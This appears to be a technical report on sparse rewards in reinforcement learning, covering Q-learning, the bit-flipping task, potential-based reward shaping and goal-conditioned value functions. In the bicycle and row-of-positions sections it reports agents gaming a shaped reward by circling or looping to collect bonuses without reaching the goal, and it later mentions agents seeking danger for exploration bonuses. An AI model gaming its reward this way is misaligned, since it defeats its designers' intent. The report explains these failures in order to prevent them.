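# Reward Shaping and Generalisation Across Goals in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning

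## Sparse rewards and the two ways to get past them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have trained programs this way to play Atari games and Go, and to control robot arms.

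Reinforcement learning struggles when rewards are *sparse*, meaning that they separate success from failure but carry no information about partial progress. Many tasks naturally have such rewards. For example, an agent may be rewarded only when a box is on its mark. An agent that starts out acting at random may never succeed, in which case every attempt earns the same reward and there is nothing to learn from. One remedy, *reward shaping*, supplements or replaces the reward with a graded signal of progress. Another keeps the reward unchanged and trains a single neural network on many different goals, in the hope that what it learns about reaching one goal helps with the others. Both remedies build on the same underlying methods, which this report explains first.

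### States, rewards and values

At each step the environment is in some *state* s. The agent picks an *action* a, the environment moves to a new state s', and the agent receives a reward r. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, and an *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

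What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. With γ = 1 and a single reward that the agent can always reach eventually, a longer route is worth as much as a shorter one, so the values don't indicate which way to go.

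Those values come in two kinds. V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return when it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. Q is the handier of the two, because an agent with the correct Q for the best policy needs no plan and no model of the world. It looks up the actions open to it and takes the one with the highest number. The *Bellman equation* ties this best-policy Q to itself one step later:

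Q(s, a) = the expected value of r + γ max Q(s', a')

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The worth of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted worth of the best thing to do next.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, turns the equation into a procedure. After every step it compares the two sides and moves the left a little toward the right:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

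Here η is a step size. Murphy works through a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 just past the far end, γ = 0.9, η = 1 and every estimate starting at zero. In the first episode the agent reaches the reward by chance, and only the estimate for moving forward from the last square changes, rising to 1. In the second episode the estimate for the middle square rises to 0.9, and in the third the estimate for the first square rises to 0.81. The value spreads backward from the reward, so all the estimates stay at zero until the agent first finds it.

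The update uses only the record (s, a, r, s'). It takes the maximum value over the next actions, regardless of which one the agent took, so any policy could have chosen a. This is called *off-policy* learning, and it lets an agent learn from its own older behaviour or from another system's logs. In practice, the agent stores its past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Each step can then be used many times, and random sampling avoids training on strongly correlated consecutive steps, which makes training more stable.

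### From a table to a network

In the corridor, Q is a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Q-learning on a table provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every pair and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. But each entry changes only when the agent visits that pair, and tables get large because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, gives the example of Go, which has roughly 10^170 positions.

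*Function approximation* replaces the table with a model that shares parameters across many inputs. A crude version sorts a thousand numbered states into ten blocks of a hundred and keeps one estimate per block. A visit to state 3 then changes the estimate for state 97, which the agent may never have seen. A neural network does something similar, but learns its own, much subtler groupings.

So learning about one input changes the output for others, and may make it worse. Murphy describes the "deadly triad" of function approximation, updating estimates from other estimates (as in the Bellman update), and off-policy data. Together they can make the parameters grow without bound, as happens even in a textbook problem with seven states where every reward is zero. One common remedy is to compute the right-hand side of the update from a frozen, slightly older copy of the network. The deep Q-network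 (DQN), which became famous for its Atari scores in 2015, combines Q-learning, a neural network, a replay buffer and such a frozen copy.

### The bit-flipping task

A toy problem shows how badly all this can fail when success is rare. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give an agent a row of n bits and a target row of the same length. Each action flips one bit. The starting and target rows are random in every episode, and an episode lasts at most n flips, which is always enough because no bit needs to be flipped more than once.

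Let each flip earn −1, except that a flip landing on the target earns 0 and ends the episode, and let γ = 0.98. (The formula in the original paper scores the state before the flip, and its training procedure goes on discounting past the end of an episode. That shifts the values but leaves the same flips best.)

The correct values are easy to work out. With one bit wrong, the best flip finishes the job and V = 0. With two wrong, V = −1. With three wrong, V = −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98, and with d wrong,

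V = −(1 − 0.98^(d−1)) / 0.02

Suppose there are three bits, the state is 000 and the target is 011. Flipping the second or third bit leaves one bit wrong, so Q = −1. Flipping the first bit leaves all three wrong, so Q = −1 + 0.98 × (−1.98), or about −2.94. The immediate reward is −1 in both cases, so only the Q-values distinguish the better flips from the worse one. An agent that had the correct Q-values would solve the task for any number of bits, but they are difficult to learn.

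Thirteen bits have 2^13 = 8,192 possible states, and forty have 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. An episode of n flips visits at most n + 1 states, counting the start. If the agent's flips bear no relation to the target, its chance of reaching the target in an episode is therefore at most about n in 2^n, or 1 in 630 for thirteen bits and 1 in 27 billion for forty. For comparison, the training schedule in Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot experiments had 160,000 episodes (200 epochs of 50 cycles, with 16 episodes per cycle).

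| Bits | States | Chance of a lucky success per episode, at most | Lucky successes expected in 160,000 episodes, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 8,192 | 1 in 630 | about 254 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 in 52,000 | about 3 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1 in 27 billion | about 0.000006 |

The experimental results fit this arithmetic well. Plain DQN solved the task only up to thirteen bits, and Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that standard algorithms will always fail beyond forty bits because they will never receive any reward other than −1.

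Suppose that every reward in the buffer is −1 and that the algorithm treats running out of flips as an interruption, not a true ending. The Bellman equation then reduces to q = −1 + 0.98q, which gives q = −50 for every flip in every state. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer one flip to another, and more training on the same data won't change that.

Better exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Some algorithms give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which helps in many problems. But as Andrychowicz and colleagues point out, the agent here already visits plenty of different states, and there are too many to cover. Even an agent that never entered the same state twice would need about 27 billion episodes to cover the forty-bit space.

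The network failed because it had too little data to learn from, not because it was too small. It had one hidden layer of 256 units, which for thirteen bits means roughly 10,000 adjustable weights. A table for thirteen bits would be much larger, with 106,496 entries for one fixed target and about 872 million for every possible target. But the network's weights are ample for the rule that solves the task, which is to flip any bit that differs from the target.

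### Information in the reward, or the goal in the input

Reward shaping adds the missing information to the reward. In the bit-flipping task, the designer can set the reward to minus the number of wrong bits. With five bits wrong, a good flip then earns −4 and a bad one −6, so even the first flip gives the agent useful feedback. Andrychowicz and colleagues accept that such a reward solves their toy problem, but doubt that the approach carries over easily to harder ones. It works here because the designer already knows how to measure progress. Shaping also changes the reward that the agent maximises, which can change the best policies. Potential-based shaping, which restricts the form of the added term, leaves those policies unchanged under certain conditions. Training on many goals instead gives the network the goal as an input and keeps the original reward for each goal, which is −1 until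 all the bits match the target, with no credit for coming close. Any guidance must then come from training on other goals, through the network parameters that the goals share.

Putting the goal into the input is not enough by itself. The DQN that stalled at thirteen bits also faced a new target in every episode, and it stalled because the reward was still sparse. The agent needs successes to learn from, and off-policy learning offers a way to get them. The target affects which flips the agent chooses but not what a flip does, so a stored flip is valid evidence about any target, including one the agent reached by accident while aiming for another. Hindsight relabelling uses this by storing the experience again under the goal the agent reached. A universal value function approximator, one model Q(s, a, g) for all states and goals, then learns from it.

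### New goals and new tasks

All of this depends on the distinction between tasks and goals, which the literature doesn't always keep. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, defines a *task* as a complete decision process: the states, the actions, the rule by which actions change states, the distribution of starting states, and the reward. Two tasks may differ in any of these parts, whereas changing the *goal* changes only the reward. Murphy makes the same distinction. Learning many goals is therefore a special case of learning many tasks, and a comparatively easy one.

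In the bit-flipping task, a different target row is a new goal. If the switches were rewired so that each action also flipped the bit's right-hand neighbour, that would be a new task, even with the same target. When only the target changes, the agent can reuse its stored experience by recomputing the rewards, because the records of what each flip did are still true. After the rewiring those records are false, and an agent that keeps training on them will learn the wrong thing. Success on unfamiliar goals therefore doesn't show that a network can cope with unfamiliar dynamics, such as video game levels that obey different rules.

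A goal does not have to specify the whole state. Andrychowicz and colleagues give each goal a yes-or-no test, the *success predicate*, and any state that passes it achieves the goal. In the thirteen-bit task, for example, "the first five bits read 10110" is a valid goal that 256 different states satisfy. Colas and colleagues also allow goals in ordinary language, such as finding an object that is either red or wooden. They let the function that measures achievement be graded, so in their usage a goal can include a shaped reward.

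The original papers use these terms differently. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "task" for a change of reward under fixed dynamics, which Colas and colleagues would call a change of goal, and reserves "goal" for cases where the reward depends on the distance to a desired state. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether an environment can be goal-conditioned apart from the method applied to it. If the learner doesn't use the separation between goal and observation, thirteen bits with a thirteen-bit target are an ordinary problem with twenty-six bits of state, half of which never change during an episode. The separation starts to matter once the learner can take a stored bit flip, swap in another target, recompute the reward and still have an accurate record.

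## The case for shaping the reward

A sparse reward omits information that the designer usually has. Someone who wants a robot arm to open a drawer knows that the gripper has to reach the handle before the drawer can move. In a simulation, they can also measure at every step how far the gripper is from the handle and how far the drawer is from being open. A reward that stays at zero until the drawer is open includes none of this information. Reward shaping lets the designer add it, and one form of shaping provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Researchers developed that form after other shaped rewards had led to unintended behaviour, most famously in an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle.

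### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal.

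Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a row and a goal just past the last one. Each move between neighbouring positions costs 1, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight to the goal from the first position earns −3 + 100 = 97. If the designer adds 3 for every rightward move between positions, the direct route earns 106, but a step right followed by a step back now earns (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1 instead of losing 2. The agent can repeat this loop and still collect the 100 afterwards, so another repetition always raises the total, and the agent does best by putting off the goal forever.

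The fix is to penalise moves to the left by as much as the designer rewards moves to the right. Klassen assigns the four positions the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also 9, then adds to the reward for each move the new position's number minus the old one's. Over a lap, the added 3 and −3 cancel, so the total reward is −2, as it was under the original reward.

### Paying for the change in potential

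Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, made this repair general. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state is. On every step from s to s' the agent receives, on top of the task's own reward, a bonus of

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Under this definition, Φ does not have to be accurate. The same policies are optimal with or without the bonus, whatever values the designer picks for Φ.

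The proof takes a few lines. Write Q* for the correct values in the original task, and subtract Φ(s) from both sides of their Bellman equation. On the right, also add γΦ(s') and take it away again. Because Φ(s') is the same for every next action a', the part taken away can go inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = the expected value of r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [ Q*(s', a') − Φ(s') ]

The reward r now has exactly the bonus F next to it. Writing Q̂ for Q* − Φ gives

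Q̂(s, a) = the expected value of r + F(s, s') + γ max Q̂(s', a')

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ must hold the correct values for that task. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, not only the best one. Shaping therefore can't make a mediocre policy look good, because a policy whose return is 2 below the best in the original task is also 2 below the best in the shaped task.

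Without discounting, the proof needs more. There must be a final state that the agent never leaves and that earns nothing further, every policy must reach it eventually, and its potential must be 0. (Klassen's goal had potential 9, but with γ = 1 subtracting 9 from all five numbers changes none of the bonuses.)

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward, in the words of their abstract, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". Some other bonuses are still harmless. In the row of positions, a designer could safely add a reward of 1.5 for each move to the right and leave moves to the left unchanged, because a lap would still lose 0.5 overall. That works only because each move carries a penalty of 1. Without the penalty, the same bonus would make each lap a net gain. Only potential-based shaping is safe for a designer who knows nothing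 about the penalties or the dynamics.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward transformations that preserve a task's optimal policies. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes, Wang and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has shaping rewards that preserve the optimal policies but cannot be derived from a potential.

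### Building a potential by hand

A safe bonus can still be useless, so the choice of Φ matters. Klassen notes that the ideal Φ would be the correct value function, which nobody has before training, so a designer should try to approximate it. Ng and colleagues did this in two small worlds.

The first was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move in any of four directions, and each step gave a reward of −1, with no discounting. A move went the intended way with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. From most squares, a random move is as likely to take the agent closer to the goal as farther away, so trying to move toward the goal brings it about 0.8 squares closer on average. Dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8 therefore gives a fair estimate of the steps remaining, and the potential is the negative of that estimate.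 On a ten-by-ten grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. Ng and colleagues compared an unshaped agent with one that used this potential and another that used half of it, which made the estimate wrong by a factor of two everywhere.

In the second world the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the state also recorded which flags it had. That makes five stages. An agent that has finished n of them has 5 − n to go, and on average is halfway through the current one, which suggests

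Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps to the finish. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate. The crude one is perhaps the more interesting, since for a fixed t it uses only the order of the stages and ignores where the flags are. Klassen concludes from the two worlds that potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards in practice.

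The bit-flipping task has an obvious potential too: minus the number of wrong bits. Take γ = 0.98 again and a state with d wrong bits. A right flip leaves d − 1 of them and a wrong flip leaves d + 1, so the bonuses are

right flip: −0.98(d − 1) + d = 0.02d + 0.98

wrong flip: −0.98(d + 1) + d = 0.02d − 0.98

With forty bits, a typical episode starts with about twenty wrong. At that point, correcting a wrong bit earns a bonus of 1.38, while flipping a correct one earns −0.58. The difference is 1.96 however many bits are wrong, so the agent can start learning before it first reaches the goal by chance.

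The earlier three-bit example is consistent with the theorem. With 000 as the state and 011 as the target, the correct values were −1 for flipping the second or third bit and about −2.94 for flipping the first. Subtracting the potential of 000, which is −2, gives values of 1 and −0.94 in the shaped task and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

A drawback of these bonuses is that they also reward wrong flips when the goal is far away. The 0.02d term in both formulas is the bonus for a move that changes nothing, and it arises because discounting shrinks a negative potential slightly at every step. The term grows with distance. At 49 wrong bits it cancels the penalty for a wrong flip, and beyond that the bonus for a wrong flip is positive. At d = 60, a right flip earns 2.18 and a wrong one 0.22. The best policy is unaffected because the right flip still earns more, but an agent that has tried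 only the wrong flip has no data showing this.

### How an episode ends

The guarantee can also fail at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample with a single decision. One action leads to a poor final state with reward 0, and the other leads to a good final state with reward 100. The starting state has potential 0, the poor state 1000 and the good state 10. With the bonus added, the return is 1000γ for the poor state and 100 + 10γ for the good one. The poor state therefore has the higher return whenever 990γ exceeds 100. This happens when γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and nearly every discount factor used in practice is far above that.

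Adding up the bonuses over a whole episode shows what went wrong. The agent gains each state's potential on arriving and gives it back on leaving, so everything in the middle cancels. After N steps the discounted bonuses come to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The agent can't choose the starting state s_0, so the second term can't influence its behaviour. But it can affect where the episode ends, and because it never leaves that final state, that state's potential is never subtracted.

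Grześ's solution is to set the potential to 0 at whatever state an episode ends in. His earlier proposal to cancel the bonus on the last step doesn't work, because a high potential one state before the end would cause the same problem. When an episode times out after a fixed number of steps, the potential of its final state must also be 0, even if that state keeps its usual potential when the agent merely passes through.

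In the bit-flipping task the target already has potential 0, so only the potential at time-outs has to be set to 0. An episode that starts with twenty wrong bits then collects exactly 20 in discounted bonuses, whether or not it reaches the target. Shaping changes when the agent receives its bonuses but doesn't change their discounted total, so it can't mislead the agent in the long run. The fixed total also limits how much shaping can help.

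### What the bonus does to a learner

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, shows how little the bonus adds to ordinary Q-learning on a table. Take two learners with the same experience. The first receives the bonuses and starts from some table Q₀. The second gets no bonuses, but starts from Q₀ + Φ. The first learner corrects its estimate by a multiple of

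r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Moving each potential next to the Q-value of its own state turns this into

r + γ max [ Q(s', a') + Φ(s') ] − [ Q(s, a) + Φ(s) ]

which is the second learner's correction. If the tables differ by Φ before an update, they differ by Φ after it, and so they always will. Most rules for picking actions depend only on the differences between the Q-values within a state, so the two learners also behave alike.

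The three-bit example shows this with a step size of 1. If the table starts at zero and the bonus is on, trying each kind of flip once changes the value of the right flip to 0.02 and that of the wrong flip to −1.94. If there is no bonus, but every flip in that state starts at −2 and the flips in neighbouring states start at those states' potentials, the same trials give −1.98 and −3.94. Both values are 2 lower than with the bonus, which matches the difference in starting values.

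Wiewiora concludes that when values are stored in a table, one should set their starting values instead of shaping the reward. He also repeats a warning that in goal-reaching tasks, starting values below the correct ones can make the search for the goal take exponential time, whereas optimistic ones keep it polynomial if the environment is deterministic. A poorly chosen potential carries the same risk.

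This makes shaping less impressive but only slightly weakens the case for it, because an agent with a sparse reward lacks an informed first guess. The alternative Wiewiora recommends is also hard to carry out with a neural network, whose initial outputs can't be set state by state. The bonus instead gives the network the designer's guess through training. Wiewiora allows that the bonus may still help where states are continuous.

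The equivalence does mean that a bonus can work well from one set of starting values and badly from another. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when. If all estimates begin at the same value Q_init, the first trial of an action raises its estimate only if

r + F(s, s') > (1 − γ) Q_init

An agent that mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value will then repeat that action, so good moves should score above the baseline and bad moves below it.

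If the bit-flipping agent's estimates start at zero, trying a flip for the first time raises its estimate when the total reward is positive and lowers it when the total is negative. With d wrong bits and the task's own reward of −1 included, the total is 0.02d − 0.02 for a right flip and 0.02d − 1.98 for a wrong one. From 2 to 98 wrong bits, right flips therefore have positive totals and wrong flips negative ones. Adding a constant to the task's reward, so that every flip gives 0 and reaching the target gives 1, leaves the best policy unchanged but can greatly change what the agent tries, because wrong flips now have positive totals whenever more than 49 bits are wrong. At d = 60, an agent that happens to try a wrong flip first will see its estimate rise above those of all the untried flips, and will keep making that flip until random exploration finds something better.

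The designer can supply such a constant through the potential. Adding 50 to the potential of every unfinished state takes 0.02 × 50 = 1 off each bonus between such states, which restores the separation. Müller and Kudenko's general formula adds b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which changes each of these bonuses by b, and they choose b to cancel both the ordinary reward per step and the starting estimates:

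b = (1 − γ) Q_init − r

This leaves the sign of the bonus, which can still be wrong, as it is beyond 49 bits. They show that no continuous potential gives the correct sign for arbitrarily small moves. Negative potentials reward small steps back, and positive ones punish small steps forward. To reduce the problem, they use potentials that grow exponentially toward the goal, so the sign depends on the size of the step and not on where it starts.

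The shift has a drawback because final states must keep potential 0. Adding 50 to every other state's potential gives the last state before the target a potential of 49, so the flip that solves the task brings a bonus of −49 along with its reward of 1. An agent whose value estimates start at zero will avoid that flip until its other estimates have fallen as well. Shifting the potentials down instead makes every ending attractive, including time-outs.

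Müller and Kudenko observed both effects when they trained a table-based agent on a grid with starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. When only the goal earned a reward, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps if the shift matched the starting estimates, and otherwise did not improve at all. When every step earned a reward of −1, the matching shift again did best, but in some of the five runs the agent got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

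The next experiments used DQN. In Mountain Car, a car too weak to climb a hill directly has to rock back and forth to build up speed, and every step gives a reward of −1. With the car's speed as the potential, only the agents with shifts of b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, did best. In Cart Pole, where every step of balancing a pole earns 1, shifts of zero or below beat the unshaped agent and positive shifts ruined learning. So although shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, as the theorem shows, a badly shifted potential can keep an agent from finding that policy in a practical amount of training time.

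The bonus may do nothing for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. In their basic form, these methods make an action more likely in proportion to the whole return that followed it. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping leaves the expected update of such a method unchanged, because the bonuses cancel in the sum. From a state with twenty wrong bits, the bonuses still to come add up to 20 whichever flip the agent makes, so they favour no particular flip. The bonuses can still make the updates more or less noisy, and a potential that greatly overstates the available reward makes them noisier. The bonus does affect Q-learning, which updates from a single step and its own estimate of the remaining return, so the bonus for a flip counts before later bonuses cancel it.

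Gupta and colleagues also report experiments in which potential-based shaping fails badly. In Cart Pole, they gave agents a bonus for copying a policy known to be good. Agents scored 498.9 when the bonus was simply added to the reward, close to the best reported score of 500, but 9 when it was given in potential-based form. However, these bonuses depended on the action, which the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't allow for. Two good actions in a row then earn γ times the bonus minus the bonus, a small negative number, so the agent is penalised for doing well. A fairer test is their Mountain Car agent with a bonus for speed, which is a property of the state. It scored 0 with potential-based shaping and 0.63 when the bonus was simply added, as one would expect if a policy-gradient learner does about as well with potential-based shaping as with the sparse reward alone.

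Forbes and colleagues found a related limit in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that agents usually need an extra bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. These bonuses can distract agents, and one popular version leads them to seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls". Several methods make the bonus safe by taking it back later, for example at the end of the episode, but none of those Forbes and colleagues tested outperformed the plain bonus. Their own method, which did outperform it, adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best and lets the total bonus depend on what the agent does.

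### Where potentials come from

All of this assumes that someone can write down the potential Φ, which is one more function to design. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, write that designing and tuning reward functions is often the main challenge in getting reinforcement learning to work.

People often find it easier to say what to do than to say how good a situation is. In a grid with the goal at the bottom right, the natural advice is "go right or down". *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi et al., 2020) examines ways to use such advice about actions. One is to let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The amount subtracted from the Q-values then differs between actions, so the agent has to add it back before choosing one.

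A later method learned such a potential from the advice during training. Behboudian and colleagues show that misleading advice can change the policy that the agent settles on under this method. The method was introduced without a correction, on the grounds that the potential started at zero, but the bonuses from any moment on add up to minus the potential at that moment, not the one at the start of training. With the missing correction in place, bad advice could no longer change the final policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning. They propose dropping potentials and instead biasing the agent's choices toward the advice early in training, then gradually reducing the bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good and still led to the best policy when it was bad.

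Other researchers have derived potentials from demonstrations, from formulas in temporal logic, and from automata that list the stages of a task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) presents the approach that so far requires the least work from the designer, who only writes a short description of the goal. The method then derives the potential using a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text.

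The agent first explores unguided while the system stores camera images. The system then draws pairs of images at random and asks the model what they have in common, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which one is closer to it. The model may also answer that neither is. From these answers a second, smaller network learns a score r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

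e^r(i) / (e^r(i) + e^r(j))

A squashing function maps the score to a number between 0 and 1. The potential is that number times 0.9, or 0 for final states. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal's reward of 1, so reaching the goal still gives a net gain when the potential drops to zero. As new images come in, the system collects more labels, updates the potential and recomputes the bonuses in the replay buffer. A proof from 2012 extends the guarantee to potentials that change during training. The flaw that Behboudian and colleagues found doesn't arise here, because this potential depends only on the state and what remains after the bonuses cancel is the same for every action.

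The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic, which trains Q-values alongside its policy, so it can benefit from the bonus in a way that a pure policy-gradient method can't. Müller and Kudenko tested the system on seven tasks for simulated robot arms, four from Meta-World and three from Franka Kitchen, with five training runs for each. They compared it with an existing method that learns a score from a model's preferences in much the same way but adds the score directly to the sparse reward. To measure the labels' accuracy, they checked 10,000 comparisons per task against the true distances. Always picking the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

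| Task | Correct labels | Score used as a potential | Score added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | faster than sparse reward | similar gain |
| Top burner | 70.2% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Button press | 59.4% | faster, and ahead of a hand-designed reward | interfered with learning |
| Window open | 54.7% | faster | similar gain |
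| Door open | 48.5% | slightly better | fell below sparse reward |
| Drawer open | 47.7% | slightly better | fell below sparse reward |

The labels were very poor. Müller and Kudenko deliberately used small models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, that run on a single graphics card, and the one they used for Meta-World selected whichever image came second at least 80% of the time. With labels like these, using the score as a reward is risky because its errors become part of what the agent maximises, whereas using it as a potential can at most slow training. The gains in the kitchen were slower and less reliable than the label accuracy alone would suggest, which Müller and Kudenko attribute to the larger range of states and movements to explore.

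To test how much accuracy matters, they replaced the model with an artificial labeller of known reliability and trained twenty agents at each level on the door task. Learning was clearly faster once 60% of the labels were correct. When every label was wrong, the bonus steered agents away from the open door, and they did worse than unshaped agents at first. They still learned to open the door, and over the full run they did better than agents trained on the sparse reward alone, possibly because a wrong potential makes an agent explore more than no guidance does.

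## The case for training on many goals

Training on many goals requires only a test of whether a state achieves a goal, whereas a potential function requires a person or model to judge which states are closer to success. Training on many goals is appealing because a failed attempt at one goal is usually a successful attempt at another. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, because the reward records only that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. If the network takes the net's position as an input, the agent can train on the shot as a success for that other position.

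This gives the agent successes at any level of skill, because every episode ends in some state that can be treated as a goal. It also saves the designer a lot of work. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier project that taught a robot to stack one brick on another, using a reward with five fairly complicated terms that needed careful weighting. A yes-or-no test for a finished stack is much easier to write, and the designer doesn't need to know how the robot should do the stacking.

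These successes are at goals other than the intended one, so they help with the intended goal only if what the network learns transfers to it. *Just Ask for Generalization*, an essay on training large neural networks, relies heavily on this transfer. It recommends training on many tasks related to the desired one, then giving the network the desired task as its input. It argues that deep networks generalise well from large and varied data, whereas searching directly for one rare success is very inefficient. The essay lists hindsight relabelling as an example of this approach.

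### One value function for every goal

An earlier system, Horde, learned about many goals at once from one stream of experience, with a separate value function for each goal. The computation it needs grows with the number of goals, and unless the value functions share parameters, learning one doesn't help with the others. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced the collection with a single network, the UVFA, that takes the goal as an input.

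Each goal g has its own *pseudo-reward* R_g and *pseudo-discount* γ_g. If the goal is to reach a particular state, these are

R_g(s, a, s') = 1 if s' = g, and 0 otherwise

γ_g(s) = 0 if s = g, and the ordinary γ otherwise

The pseudo-discount also marks where an attempt ends, since a discount of 0 removes everything that happens after the goal. It has to depend on the goal because a state that ends an attempt at one goal may be on the way to another. In the bit-flipping task with γ = 0.98, a flip that leaves k wrong bits has a correct value of 0.98^k, which is 1 if it solves the task and 0.98 if one wrong bit remains. Dividing the earlier values, which used a reward of −1 per flip, by 50 and adding 1 gives the same numbers, so the same flips are best.

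Schaul and colleagues compare two ways to build the network. The *concatenated* architecture joins the state and the goal into one input. The *two-stream* architecture uses one network, φ, to turn the state into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and another network, ψ, to do the same for the goal. A simple function then combines the two embeddings into a value, such as the dot product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. When the network estimates Q-values, φ receives the action along with the state. Since goals are often states, the two streams can share their early layers.

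The two-stream design allows faster training in two stages. Suppose the correct values are known for many pairs of states and goals. The first stage arranges them in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. It then fits a short list of numbers to each row and column so that the dot product of a row's list and a column's list is close to the entry where they meet. This is matrix factorisation, a standard problem whose solution doesn't depend on what the states and goals look like. The second stage trains φ to produce each state's list from the state, and ψ to produce each goal's list from the goal. In Lava World, a small grid with deadly lava blocks and doors that teleport the agent to the next room, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values.

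The lists can be short. In a grid with four rooms, Schaul and colleagues found that a few numbers per state and goal were enough for optimal behaviour, although adding more kept reducing the errors in the values. The bit-flipping task shows how this can happen. If each of the thirteen bits is written as +1 or −1, the resulting thirteen numbers can serve as the embedding of both states and targets. If d bits are wrong, the dot product is 13 − 2d. A right flip raises it by 2 and a wrong flip lowers it by 2, so thirteen numbers rank the flips correctly for all 67 million pairs of state and target. The correct values, 0.98^k, lie on a slight curve, which more numbers would fit better without changing which flip the agent picks.

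A learning agent has no table of correct values to start from. One solution is to let a Horde learn a limited set of goals and fill the table with its estimates. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where each goal was to eat a particular pellet, Schaul and colleagues trained a UVFA on 29 such value functions, and it gave good approximations for pellets outside that set. The other solution is *direct bootstrapping*, which applies Q-learning to the UVFA itself. The algorithm picks a recorded step and a goal at random, and updates

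Q(s, a, g) ← Q(s, a, g) + η [ R_g + γ_g(s') max Q(s', a', g) − Q(s, a, g) ]

This combines all three parts of the deadly triad and also asks the network to generalise over goals, so training easily becomes unstable. A smaller step size helps but slows learning down. Schaul and colleagues also changed the function that combines the embeddings, from the dot product to

Q(s, a, g) = γ^(distance between φ(s, a) and ψ(g))

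The output now always lies between 0 and 1, as the correct values do, so the estimates can't grow without bound. The agent still fell short of optimal behaviour. Later methods limit the estimates in similar ways. Andrychowicz and colleagues clip their training targets to the range from −50 to 0, and *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* reports that estimates frequently diverged when they were not bounded.

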